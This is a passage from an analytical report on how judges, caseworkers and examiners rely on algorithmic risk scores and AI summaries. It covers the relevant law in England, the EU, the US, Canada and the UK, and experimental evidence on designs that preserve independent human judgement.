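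De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Their data cover 11,802 reports from before and after the software was introduced. Workers responded to the software. The share of highest-risk cases they investigated rose from 58 per cent to 71 per cent after its introduction, while the overall rate stayed at around 45 per cent.

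However, workers did not follow the tool blindly. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher, compared with around 30 per cent of the others. They investigated 66 per cent of the cases that the software marked for mandatory investigation, but only 57 per cent of those it had marked by mistake. Later events supported their judgement of the underestimated cases. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county offered services to more than half of those whose scores were too low and to 15 per cent of the rest.

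Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. Most of the errors were small. The recalculated score is only what the software should have displayed, so the study shows that workers noticed when the displayed score differed from it, not that they could predict harm better than a working version of the tool. Some of the differences arose because information about the adults in a case changed later, so the recalculated scores may include facts that nobody had at the time of the call.

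This makes the result easier to reconcile with the one on bail judges. People may be worse than an algorithm at ordinary prediction and still notice when it has gone badly wrong. The call workers were also better placed to notice, because they had heard the caller, could open the county's original records, and had learned to make these decisions before the software existed. The bail judges mostly worked from a report that contained the algorithm's inputs and a few other facts. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers hired after the tool's introduction would do as well, since they would never have practised without it.

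### The case for following the recommendation

If most overrides are no better than chance, a defendant's freedom depends partly on which judge is on duty. In the RAND Corporation study *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk*, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) found that 15 per cent of judges followed release recommendations less than 40 per cent of the time, while 22 per cent followed them more than 70 per cent of the time. The judges' area, age and previous occupation helped to predict which group they belonged to, but the judges' observed characteristics left half of the variation unexplained.

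Judges who often followed the recommendations released more than three times as many defendants as those who seldom did. Yet the recidivism rate was no different, and racial disparities in detention shrank as judges followed the tool more. Anwar and colleagues conclude that if the reluctant judges followed the tool more often, courts could release more people without affecting public safety. Garrett and Monahan, in *Judging Risk*, also identify inconsistent use as a central problem with these tools, one that critics had largely neglected while debating whether the tools were valid or biased.

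Variation between judges is a strong argument for recommendations in bail. Two people with the same charge and record have a reasonable claim to the same treatment, and a written rule is easier to criticise and amend than the habits of 62 judges. A tool that only presented evidence would leave that variation in place, or might increase it if judges chose to read different evidence.

When adjudicators consistently follow a tool's recommendations, its mistakes also affect more cases. If the Dane County judge had followed the tool every time, cash bail would have risen by about 11 percentage points. In Allegheny County, a faulty score would have determined the decision in every case where it appeared. Differences between adjudicators are unfair to the people who get the harsher one, but they also limit how many people an error in the tool harms.

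An override can also look like a mistake because the adjudicator was pursuing an aim that the researchers did not measure. Suppose a judge releases a slightly riskier defendant because the defendant is the only carer for two children. At the same release rate, this choice raises expected misconduct, so Angelova and colleagues' method would count it against the judge. They answer that the law in that city allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and that their results were similar across types of misconduct and groups of defendants. That is a good answer for bail, but it shows that the judge went outside the mandate, not that the judge predicted badly. They accept that their method fits sentencing less well, because the law lets judges pursue several aims at once.

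Call workers also have more than one legitimate aim. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that a worker may trust the risk score and still decide against an investigation because one has just taken place or because the call provides a good explanation.

The missing outcomes are also a problem, because every method of filling them in requires assumptions. Angelova and colleagues calculate that, without the near-random assignment of judges, their data would be compatible with anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent of judges doing worse than the algorithm. Their much more precise estimate of 90 per cent depends on extending a trend from the people whom judges released to those they did not. They got similar results from several ways of doing this, so the finding probably does not depend on one particular calculation. But an agency that simply compared the outcomes of its overrides with those of its followed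 recommendations would lack these safeguards, and could punish staff for the mistakes it can see while giving them no credit for those they prevented.

In benefits and asylum cases, even this kind of comparison is usually impossible, because no later event proves that Hale could stand for only two hours or that the police beat Nasser. A researcher could ask several experienced adjudicators to decide the same file separately and treat their shared answer as correct. If they all agree, an override that contradicts their answer is probably a mistake, but if they split four to three, it may only show that the adjudicator agreed with the three.

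## When does the law treat a tool's output as the decision?

In English law, an official who has a power to decide must use it herself, a rule that courts applied long before agencies had software. She abdicates the power if she lets another person choose the outcome, and she "fetters" her discretion if she applies a policy so rigidly that she will not consider an exception.

### The rule against surrendering a decision

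In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), a company wanted to dig gravel from good farmland, and the housing minister had the power to allow it. His policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The agriculture minister did object, so the housing minister refused permission and gave the objection as his reason. The High Court quashed the refusal because the housing minister had treated his colleague's opinion as a veto, although he could have given it great weight.

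This reasoning can apply even when the adviser is not a person. If a benefits office refused every claim its software marked "deny", its examiners would be in the housing minister's position, even though they signed the decisions.

Officials may still follow a policy nearly all the time. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971), a company had spent about £4 million on gas cylinders that cost roughly £20 each. The ministry could give grants for new equipment but refused them for any item costing under £25. The House of Lords upheld the refusal, because an authority with many applications may adopt a policy as long as it will listen to anyone with something new to say. By the same logic, an examiner could accept 99 recommendations in 100 without breaking the rule, provided she would consider reasons for rejecting any of them.

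A recent challenge to a digital system also failed. Computer Weekly's *High Court dismisses judicial review against eVisa system* describes two people whose online immigration records were faulty for six and nine months, during which they could not claim benefits. The Home Office refused to give them other proof of status, and they argued that this blanket policy fettered its discretion. The court disagreed because the regulations allowed the home secretary to choose a wholly digital system. She had made that choice herself, whereas the minister in *Lavender* had let a colleague decide for him. The fettering rule is therefore more likely to help someone whose caseworker deferred to a tool than someone who objects to an agency's choice of software.

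That person would have to prove that the decision-maker deferred. The company in *Lavender* could do so because the minister had explained his reasoning in a letter. A caseworker who copies "refuse" from a screen and then writes her own reasons leaves no such evidence, and an asylum claimant may not know that a tool was used. Norris, then the responsible minister, told Parliament in April 2026 that the Home Office did not give claimants details of its processes or tools, and had not changed this when it introduced AI.

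### A credit score that counted as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made it harder for organisations to avoid this rule by having a person make the final choice. Lawyers usually call the case SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved.

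A lender had refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data. The company told her her score and explained in general terms how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

Article 22 has three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and software had plainly produced the score in this case. The effect was significant because, on the German court's findings, a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Producing a score is therefore itself an automated decision when the recipient "draws strongly" on it.

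The Court also worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ the explanation that Article 22 decisions require. The bank could not give her one either, because it generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

A score that counts as an automated decision under SCHUFA can still be lawful, because Article 22 allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. A benefits or asylum agency would normally need a law, and the safeguards must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and challenge the result. Stricter limits apply to data about health or political opinions, which most disability and asylum claims contain. Criminal courts come under a separate directive, so Article 22 would not govern a bail score.

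Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks used it. The same score could be a decision in an office that nearly always follows it and only information in one that does not.

### A recommendation, a flag and a summary

Suppose a company supplies recommendations to a European benefits office, and examiners refuse 97 of every 100 claims marked "deny". This closely resembles SCHUFA, and a court would probably treat the recommendation as the decision. If the examiners refused only 60 of the 100, it would be hard to say that they drew strongly on the recommendation.

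But decision-makers can agree with a tool without relying on it, as the Dane County bail trial showed. The phrase "in almost all cases" could describe an office where nobody opens the files, or one whose examiners would have refused most of the same claims without the tool. To distinguish the two, a court would need evidence of what examiners decide on their own, and few agencies collect it.

SCHUFA's reasoning also fits an outside supplier better than an agency's own software. The CJEU stressed that the case involved three parties, which is how the gap in explanations arose. If an agency both runs the tool and decides the claim, the claimant can at least ask the same body about the tool and the decision. The dispute would then be whether the agency's decision was "solely" automated even though an official signed it.

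Flags usually affect the decision less directly. The alert about Thomas Hale's date of birth could lead to an award or a corrected denial, so it does not settle the outcome as the low credit score did in SCHUFA. But if a fraud flag automatically stopped a claimant's payments, that would be an automated decision even without the SCHUFA ruling, because no human would decide whether to stop them.

Summaries fit the test worst, because two caseworkers could read the same summary of an asylum interview and reach opposite decisions, whereas a bank that received a low score knew what to do with it. Still, a caseworker may rely on a summary more heavily than any bank relied on a score if it is the only account of the interview she reads. SCHUFA leaves some room to argue that such a summary counts as a decision, because the CJEU said that "decision" can cover acts affecting people in many ways. But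 the court's reasoning depended on a link between a particular score and a particular result. A one-sided summary that leaves only one possible outcome would come closer to meeting the test, but the claimant would first have to discover what it had left out.

### The EU AI Act sorts tools by their purpose

The EU's AI Act of 2024 asks what a system is for, before anyone has used it. It lists "high-risk" uses, and three of them cover most adjudicators:

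- **Benefits.** Systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.
- **Asylum.** Systems that help authorities examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits, including assessing the reliability of evidence.
- **Courts.** Systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts.

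None of these requires the system to recommend an outcome. Helping an official examine an asylum application is enough, so a tool that summarises applications could qualify. A tool that finds relevant case law for a judge could also qualify. The Act's introductory text excludes purely administrative work in courts, such as removing names from judgments.

Article 6(3) then makes an exception for a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome. The system must perform a narrow procedural task; improve the result of work a human has already completed; detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it; or perform a task that is preparatory to an assessment. The exception never applies to a system that profiles people, which excludes most risk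 scores because they evaluate a person to predict behaviour.

The Act's introductory text lists indexing, searching and text processing as examples of preparatory work, on the grounds that such work has very little effect on the assessment that follows. This is plausible for software that lists page numbers, but much less so for a summary that omits the one answer on which a claim depends. The supplier could still call such a summary "text processing". The supplier is also the first to judge whether its system qualifies for the exception, and must document its reasons.

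Quality flags raise the same doubt. An alert about a finished draft seems to fit the exception for improving completed human work. But Hale's flag could turn a denial into an award, which is a material influence by any ordinary meaning. (If the check simply compares a date with a table, it may not count as AI under the Act at all, since the definition is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people.)

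Classification matters because Article 14, on human oversight, applies only to high-risk systems. It requires designers to enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. Under the article, those people should also stay aware of automation bias, especially when a system provides "information or recommendations" for human decisions. This wording recognises that information can produce over-reliance too. But the article does not apply to a summary tool that its supplier has successfully classed as preparatory.

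Even where Article 14 applies, making people aware that a tool can be wrong may have little effect. The students in Skitka's flight simulator knew that their automated aid could be wrong, and many followed it anyway.

These duties are not yet in force. An amending law has moved their start date for the uses listed above from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For high-risk AI in regulated products, the date is August 2, 2028. The original Act gave the European Commission until February 2, 2026, to publish guidelines with examples of what is and is not high-risk, but the Commission missed the deadline. Suppliers of summary tools have a strong interest in those examples.

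### Loomis and the judge's own reasons

*State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin Supreme Court case, is the best-known US case about a risk score in court. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a commercial tool, rated him a high risk for reoffending. The sentencing judge mentioned the rating, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, when he ruled out probation. Loomis received six years in prison and five years of supervision.

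Loomis argued that the score violated his right to due process. The company would not disclose how it weighed the factors, so he could not check the score's accuracy, and the score described groups of offenders instead of him individually. The court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use such scores. They may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the determinative factor in deciding whether the person can live safely under supervision. They must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report containing a score must also warn of its limitations, including the secrecy of the method and concerns about its treatment of minority offenders.

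The court accepted that the score had not determined Loomis's sentence, partly because the sentencing judge later said he would have imposed the same one without it. He may well have been right, but a judge who has already seen "high risk" can find independent reasons in almost any criminal record. Under Loomis, the test is therefore whether the judge relied on the score, but courts can apply it by reading the judge's own explanation. Chief Justice Roggensack drew a sharper line in a separate opinion, writing that a court may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. It is hard to see how an appeal court could tell from a transcript which of the two a judge had done.

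### "Principal basis" in US agencies

Under M-25-21, an April 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, a federal agency's use of AI is "high-impact" when the output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The definition applies whether or not a human oversees the decision. Agencies must presume that some uses are high-impact, including deciding requests for critical federal benefits, unless they document a finding that a particular tool is not. For high-impact uses, they must test the tool before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train the people who operate it, and offer a way to appeal.

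"Principal basis" is a test of reliance, and it suits evidence-surfacing tools better than SCHUFA does. If an examiner reads only the tool's summary of Hale's file, that summary is a principal basis for her decision even though it recommends nothing, but it is not if she reads all 640 pages. The agency has to classify the tool in advance, based on how it expects examiners to work. If it expects them to read the whole file, it may classify the tool as low-impact, and that classification could be wrong within a month if a heavy workload leads examiners to read only the summary.

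The memorandum is also an instruction to agencies, not a statute. It does not bind courts, so it would not have helped Loomis or a defendant in Kentucky.

### Canada counts assistance

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, last revised in 2025, applies largely regardless of how much officials rely on a tool. Its definition of an automated decision system includes technology that either assists or replaces human judgement. The directive covers systems that federal departments use to make administrative decisions about people, or assessments related to those decisions. A tool that recommended denying Hale's claim would be covered no matter how often examiners rejected its advice. A summary also assists judgement, but whether it counts as an "assessment" of the claimant is debatable.

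The department completes a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four impact levels, based on how serious and how reversible its effects could be. Software may decide alone at the two lower levels, but a human must make the final decision at the two higher ones. The directive also requires departments to tell people about the automation, whereas the Home Office does not tell people about its asylum tools.

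This approach is easier to enforce, because a department cannot avoid its duties by claiming that its staff use their own judgment. But the final human decision could still be a formality, since a caseworker who approves whatever the tool produces meets the requirement that a human decide, unless somebody checks how she does it.

### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new provisions, in force since February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. Ministers can specify in regulations what does or does not count as meaningful.

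Under this wording, a signature is not enough. An official who approves a denial without opening the file has been involved, but not meaningfully. It is less clear whether reading the reasons on the screen would be enough, or whether she must consult the evidence and be able to change the result. SCHUFA does not settle the point for British courts, because they may take account of CJEU judgments from after 2020 but do not have to follow them.

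The Act relaxed the general ban on solely automated decisions but kept tighter limits for decisions that use sensitive data. In the invented example from earlier, Karim Nasser's asylum claim rests on his work as a journalist and his presence at a protest, so it probably reveals his political opinions. If the caseworker's involvement was not meaningful, the Home Office would need either Nasser's explicit consent, or both a substantial public interest and a law that requires or permits the automated decision.

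This test works well for a tool that recommends refusal. It works less well for one that produces a summary, because a caseworker who spends two hours on a decision and writes careful reasons has clearly been involved, even if she relied throughout on a summary that left out Nasser's correction of a date.

### The legal opinion on the UK asylum tools

The most detailed attempt to apply existing law to summaries is Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion on the Home Office's two asylum tools. The barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson wrote it, according to EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims*. The opinion is advice rather than a court ruling, and the group that commissioned it opposes the tools. The barristers worked from public information, and no judge had heard the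 Home Office's side.

The opinion states that, on the barristers' current understanding, caseworkers are neither giving up their decisions on asylum claims to the software nor fettering their discretion, because the tools serve as aids. That could change if caseworkers used the tools differently in practice.

Its main argument starts from the fact that both tools create new text rather than index the existing sources. The barristers suggest that a tool could instead list the paragraphs in which a claimant describes being tortured. Unlike such a list, a summary lets the caseworker skip the claimant's own words, which is a legal problem because asylum decision-makers must take everything material into account. They add that it is not enough for the AI to have considered a piece of evidence if the caseworker has not.

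If Nasser's caseworker read the whole transcript and not just the summary, she would have done nothing wrong according to the opinion. If she relied only on the summary and it omitted his correction, he could argue that she had ignored relevant evidence or based her decision on a serious mistake of fact. He might not need to prove that she used the tool. If the refusal letter held the wrong date against him but didn't mention his correction, he could challenge it whatever had caused the mistake.

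Two of the opinion's other arguments depend less on what the caseworker read. The barristers consider that fairness entitles claimants to know about the AI and to see its output, especially the interview summary, which claimants are well placed to correct. They also argue that an inaccurate summary breaches the data protection duty to keep personal data accurate. On that view, a summary with the wrong date would be unlawful even if the caseworker noticed the error and did not rely on it.

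The Home Office might answer that a summary resembles a caseworker's own notes, which no one would expect her to send to the claimant for approval. The barristers would presumably reply by pointing to the pilot, in which specialists removed 9 per cent of summaries, and to the harm a mistaken refusal can do to the claimant. The disputed claim is probably the opinion's most important, since a claimant who never learns about the summary can hardly challenge it. But it extends older fairness cases to a new kind of document, so a court could reasonably accept or reject it.

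The opinion also argues that the Home Office had a duty to investigate the tools before adopting them. Under the *Tameside* principle, a public body must take reasonable steps to gather the information it needs. The barristers say the department must therefore measure how often each tool is inaccurate, check whether decisions get worse, whether the tools discriminate and whether alternatives would work as well, and then keep monitoring the tools. On this argument, a court would examine the department's evidence about its tools, and a claimant would not have to show what an individual caseworker relied on.

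The opinion is less convincing on guidance. The barristers say they can find no clear instruction that caseworkers must fully consider the original material, but they also quote a Home Office letter that refers to a requirement to review the full transcript. Norris told Parliament the following month that caseworkers must read all the evidence. But an answer to Parliament is not guidance for staff, and Norris also said that the policy search tool had no standard operating procedure, although caseworkers had received training on it.

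A tribunal may also undo the effect of a bad summary on appeal without ruling on the tool. The barristers themselves count a robust appeals process as a safeguard, though the backlog of asylum appeals can make correction slow.

The barristers worry less about some uses of summaries by judges. A judge preparing for a hearing might sensibly use one to get through years of routine correspondence, because lawyers at the hearing can point out anything important the summary missed. Asylum caseworkers, by contrast, decide without holding such a hearing first.

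### The government's reply

*Home Office use of AI in asylum cases could be unlawful* (The Independent, 2026) quotes the Home Office's reply that "AI will not decide asylum claims." Norris said the tools are designed so that caseworkers cannot decide a claim using them alone. Neither statement addresses the charge that a caseworker could make the decision herself on incomplete information. They rebut only an accusation of automated decision-making, which the opinion does not make. Norris also described the tools as providing "insightful information that further informs outcomes", which accepts that they contribute to decisions.

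The government has a better answer on a smaller point, whether the opinion should assess the tools against its AI Playbook, guidance for departments published in February 2025. Norris replied that the pilots predated the Playbook. That is true of the 2024 pilots, but Alsherif and Deen note that both tools went into full use after it came out. The barristers concede that the Home Office probably has no direct legal duty to follow the Playbook as a whole, though they expect courts to consult it when deciding what is reasonable and fair.

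### Form or reliance?

The rules divide according to whether they examine the tool or the person using it.

| Rule | What brings a tool within it | Effect of a human signature |
|---|---|---|
| English fettering rule | The official surrenders her judgement | None, if she did not use her own judgement |
| GDPR Article 22 after SCHUFA | The recipient draws strongly on an automated output | May not prevent the output from being the decision |
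| UK law since 2026 | No meaningful human involvement | Not enough by itself |
| *Loomis* | The score determines the sentence | The judge must also give independent reasons |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | The output is a principal basis for the decision | None |
| Canada's directive | The system assists or replaces judgement | None, but higher-impact decisions need a human |
| EU AI Act | The system's intended purpose is on a list | None, but preparatory tools may be exempt |

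Canada's rules and the EU AI Act classify a tool mainly by its form, not by its actual influence on decisions. An agency can therefore apply them before buying a tool, and a claimant doesn't have to prove what an official was thinking. But classifying by form can understate or overstate a tool's influence. The EU's exception for preparatory work rests on the assumption that searching and text processing hardly affect the decision, while Canada's rules cover a recommendation even if every examiner ignores it.

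The fettering rule, SCHUFA, the UK test and *Loomis* depend on how much the official actually relied on the tool, which is closer to what matters to the claimant. They are also harder to enforce, since the evidence of reliance is usually in the agency's logs or the official's memory. M-25-21 is also worded in terms of reliance, but an agency applies it in advance, so in practice it depends on a forecast of how officials will use the tool.

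For a summary, the older duty to consider the relevant evidence may be a stronger protection than any of the rules about automated decisions. But even that duty has a limit. Suppose Nasser's caseworker reads the summary first and forms a low opinion of his honesty. She then reads the whole transcript, including his correction, which she dismisses as an excuse. She would probably satisfy every one of these reliance tests, because she considered all the evidence and exercised her own judgement, even if she would have believed him had she read the transcript first.

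## Which design choices protect independent judgement, and what do they cost?

Agencies can stop a summary from influencing how a caseworker reads Karim Nasser's transcript by having her read the evidence and record a view before the software shows her anything. They can also change what the tool shows, whether it explains its advice, and how managers treat staff who disagree with it. Most of these measures take time, and agencies usually buy the software to save time.

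### Recording a view first

*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) compared different ways of presenting a risk score. In one experiment, 1,156 members of the public predicted whether real defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. In the other, 732 people predicted whether borrowers would default. Each participant judged 40 cases and earned more for more accurate probability estimates.

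One group did not see the tool's score, and a second saw it as a plain number. Of the other groups, one saw the score already filled in as their answer, another saw it with an explanation, another saw it only after making their own prediction, and another learned the real outcome after each case. The table gives average accuracy for four of the groups and for the tool alone, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

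| What participants saw | Bail | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| No score | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Plain score | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Score after their own prediction | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Plain score, then the real outcome | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Tool alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

People who predicted first did best in both experiments, though by a small margin, and they still did worse than the tool. The order may not explain all of their advantage, because their first predictions in the bail experiment, made before they saw the score for that case, averaged 0.772, compared with 0.750 for people who never saw a score. Green and Chen conclude that seeing the scores for earlier cases had trained these people. An examiner who has decided thousands of claims probably has less to learn this way.

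*Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019), an experiment with 554 people, found that a risk score raised participants' estimates 25.9 per cent more strongly for black defendants than for white ones. In the later bail experiment, predicting first also reduced racial disparities. Participants who saw the plain score made final predictions that leaned 2.3 percentage points further towards high risk, relative to the score, for black defendants than for white ones. The gap was 0.6 points among those who predicted first.

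Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt quick, habitual decisions and make people think. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that identified it correctly 75 per cent of the time. Some had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some had to click a button to see it.

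When the AI was wrong, people using these designs chose the same ingredient as the AI 48 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for people who saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. They chose the right ingredient 27 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent. People with no AI chose it 49 per cent of the time, so the designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost when people saw the AI's wrong suggestion immediately. Across all the questions, the designs did not improve accuracy. Buçinca and colleagues also found no significant difference between the three designs, so answering first was not detectably better than waiting.

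Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. The more they trusted a system and wanted to keep using it, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. An agency that chose a design by asking staff which they preferred could therefore pick the one that protects claimants least. On the full task, which included choosing a replacement ingredient, the forcing designs significantly improved performance when the AI was wrong only among people who enjoy mental effort.

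*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) reports a more recent trial, in which trainee teachers at a Chinese university read about classroom problems and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Some chose before seeing AI advice and others afterwards, and half of the advice was deliberately misleading. When the advice was misleading, trainees who had chosen first gave the experts' answer 53.5 per cent of the time, compared with 37.3 per cent for the others. When the advice was good, the figures were 65.2 and 66.2 per cent, although the trial was too small to rule out a modest loss of accuracy from choosing first.

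The benefit of choosing first was larger in Yan's experiment than it would be with a good tool, because so much of the advice was wrong. If the same rates held and the advice was right nine times in ten, people who chose first would be correct 64.0 per cent of the time and the others 63.3 per cent.

### What happens after the first answer

An early judgement protects a claimant only if the adjudicator keeps to it after seeing the advice. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people in Spain judged three mock criminal cases from witness statements. A supposed AI system assessed guilt correctly in the first two cases and wrongly in the third. In the third case, 66 per cent of those who judged before seeing the AI's assessment were right at that point, compared with 37 per cent of those who saw it first.

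The first group then saw the wrong assessment and could confirm or change their first answer, and most of the protection disappeared. Only 43 per cent now gave the right answer, compared with 34 per cent of the other group at the same step, a difference that could be due to chance. Saving the first answer could still help an agency, because a reviewer could see which decisions changed after the advice appeared.

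Professionals who make their own judgement first may then give a tool's advice too little weight. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) gave 19 veterinary radiologists 40 X-rays of dogs and a tool that flagged possible findings. Eleven saw the flags immediately, and eight saw them only after making a provisional diagnosis. Those eight agreed with the tool less often, whether it was right or wrong, and changed only 5 per cent of the provisional diagnoses that conflicted with it. Overall accuracy was 91 per cent with immediate flags, 90 per cent with delayed ones and 94 per cent for the tool alone. The radiologists who diagnosed first also found the tool less useful and, when they disagreed with it, were less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

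Recording a diagnosis first took no measurable extra time, with each X-ray taking about 190 seconds on average in both groups. Benefits offices should not expect the same result. A radiologist has to look at the X-ray whether or not she records a diagnosis first, but a recommendation saves Thomas Hale's examiner time mainly by letting her read less of his 640-page file. She would lose that saving if she had to read the file and form her own view of his disability claim first.

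*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found the same reluctance to change in ten datasets covering medicine, misinformation and rearrest. People who had already formed a view adopted correct AI advice that contradicted it only 34 per cent of the time, and resisted wrong advice 80 per cent of the time. Participants in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, who saw advice only when it contradicted their answer, were better at telling good advice from bad. They kept 84 per cent of their correct answers and 41 per cent of their wrong ones, but their overall accuracy was not significantly better than with ordinary advice.

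Berger and colleagues propose that an official and the software decide each case separately, so that officials don't have to weigh the software's advice. If the two agree, that decision stands, and if they disagree, a second official breaks the tie. If Hale's examiner found him disabled and the software did not, another examiner would decide, and neither examiner would see the software's answer before deciding. Combining existing human and AI decisions in this way was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the advice.

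The method needs a second official in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, which is a lot for an office with a backlog. It also lets more of the AI's mistakes through. A tie-breaker rejected the AI's answer in only 47 per cent of the disagreements where it was wrong, because people tend to find the same cases difficult. The method was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77 per cent of the time, but that gain would probably not extend to a group of claimants for whom the AI was usually wrong.

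The order matters for summaries as well as recommendations. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of customer reviews swayed shoppers most when the summary was negative and came before the reviews. When shoppers read the reviews first, the summary often had no effect. If caseworkers respond the same way, an unfavourable summary of Nasser's interview would sway them less after they had read the transcript, but it would also save them less time.

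### What the tool shows

Showing the adjudicator evidence on both sides gives her something to weigh against her first impression. In the experiments described earlier, it made people less likely to follow a wrong prediction of a house price but did not improve their estimates of income. Evidence on both sides also takes longer to read than a single answer. Requiring two lists can create a false balance, for example by putting five trivial points in favour of light work beside the one medical finding that rules it out.

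Links to exact passages add less work because they let an examiner check a statement in seconds, but they lead only to passages that the software selected. The closest test is *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions in which some people saw AI suggestions highlighted within the text. Highlighting had no notable effect on over-reliance, and wrong suggestions misled people in every format. When the AI gave only a label and the label was wrong, tutors were also wrong in 66 per cent of cases, and members of the public in 76 per cent.

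A tool can also list what it did not search. Under Hale's summary, the examiner might read: "Not searched: handwritten clinic notes, pages 412 to 455." This notice is easy to display and helps her find the unsearched material, but she then has 44 pages to read. It also does not identify passages that the software searched but wrongly ignored.

General warnings have had mixed results. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that a warning reduced how much people absorbed an AI's bias in a simulated medical task, though the participants were not medical experts. Many of Skitka's students still followed their flight aid after a similar warning. A list of unread pages may work better because the examiner can act on it, but that is a guess.

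### Why explanations can make wrong advice more convincing

Buçinca and colleagues argue that people rarely check the reasoning in each explanation, because doing so is hard work. Instead, people form a general impression of how competent the software is, and an explanation improves that impression whatever it contains. Those who favour explanations, by contrast, expect the adjudicator to check the reasoning and reject the advice when the reasoning is bad.

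An examiner who does check can also be misled, because an explanation can work like the one-sided summary of Hale's file, with every fact true but selected to support the software's answer. The software would select supporting facts whether its answer was right or wrong, so they do little to help her tell good advice from bad.

In Green and Chen's later study, explanations did not make people more accurate than a plain score did. With explanations, participants in the loan task relied more on the score when it was more accurate, but those in the bail task relied more on it when it was less accurate. In Benk and Miller's word puzzles, explained recommendations reduced the amount of evidence people needed before deciding more than any other kind of help did. Berger and colleagues found that expert dermatologists did no better with explained advice than with plain advice.

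Removing explanations may leave a claimant unable to challenge a decision, or an auditor unable to find a fault in the software. An agency could record the software's explanation but show it to the examiner only after she has written her own reasons. She could then use it to look for a fact she had missed.

### Time, blame and reasons

Adjudicators can use these protections only if they have time. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how far pathology experts moved from their first assessment towards the software's. On average they moved about halfway (0.51, where 0 meant ignoring the software and 1 meant adopting its assessment), and they moved further under time pressure. If each claim took ten more minutes, an office that decides 1,000 claims a month would need about 167 more hours a month, roughly the work of one more examiner.

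Managers also decide what staff are accountable for. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer automation-bias errors in a simulated flight task when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. An office that holds staff accountable only for the number of decisions they make should not expect the same benefit.

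A recommendation lets an official share the blame for a bad outcome, so she may feel less responsible for it. But Green and Chen also warn of "moral crumple zones", in which the person operating a system takes the blame for faults its designers created. If an agency punishes an examiner for every override that turns out badly but never for following a bad recommendation, she has a good reason to stop overriding. Under a fairer rule, the agency would review both kinds of mistake and judge her by what she could have known from the file.

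Kentucky required judges to give a reason only when they departed from the recommendation, which made agreement the easier choice. If a reason takes three minutes to write and an examiner overrides 100 of 1,000 recommendations, explaining only the overrides would take her 5 hours, and explaining every decision would take 50. Explaining the overrides and a random tenth of the agreements would take 9.5 hours, and she would not know in advance which agreements she had to justify. Requiring her to cite a fact that the tool did not mention would make it harder to copy the tool's reasons.

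Judges' stated reasons for departing from an algorithm's advice need checking against the pattern of their decisions. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a study of sentencing found that age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges departed from the advice. A judge may write "steady job" on the form but is unlikely to write "race", so a review of the forms alone could miss any influence race had.

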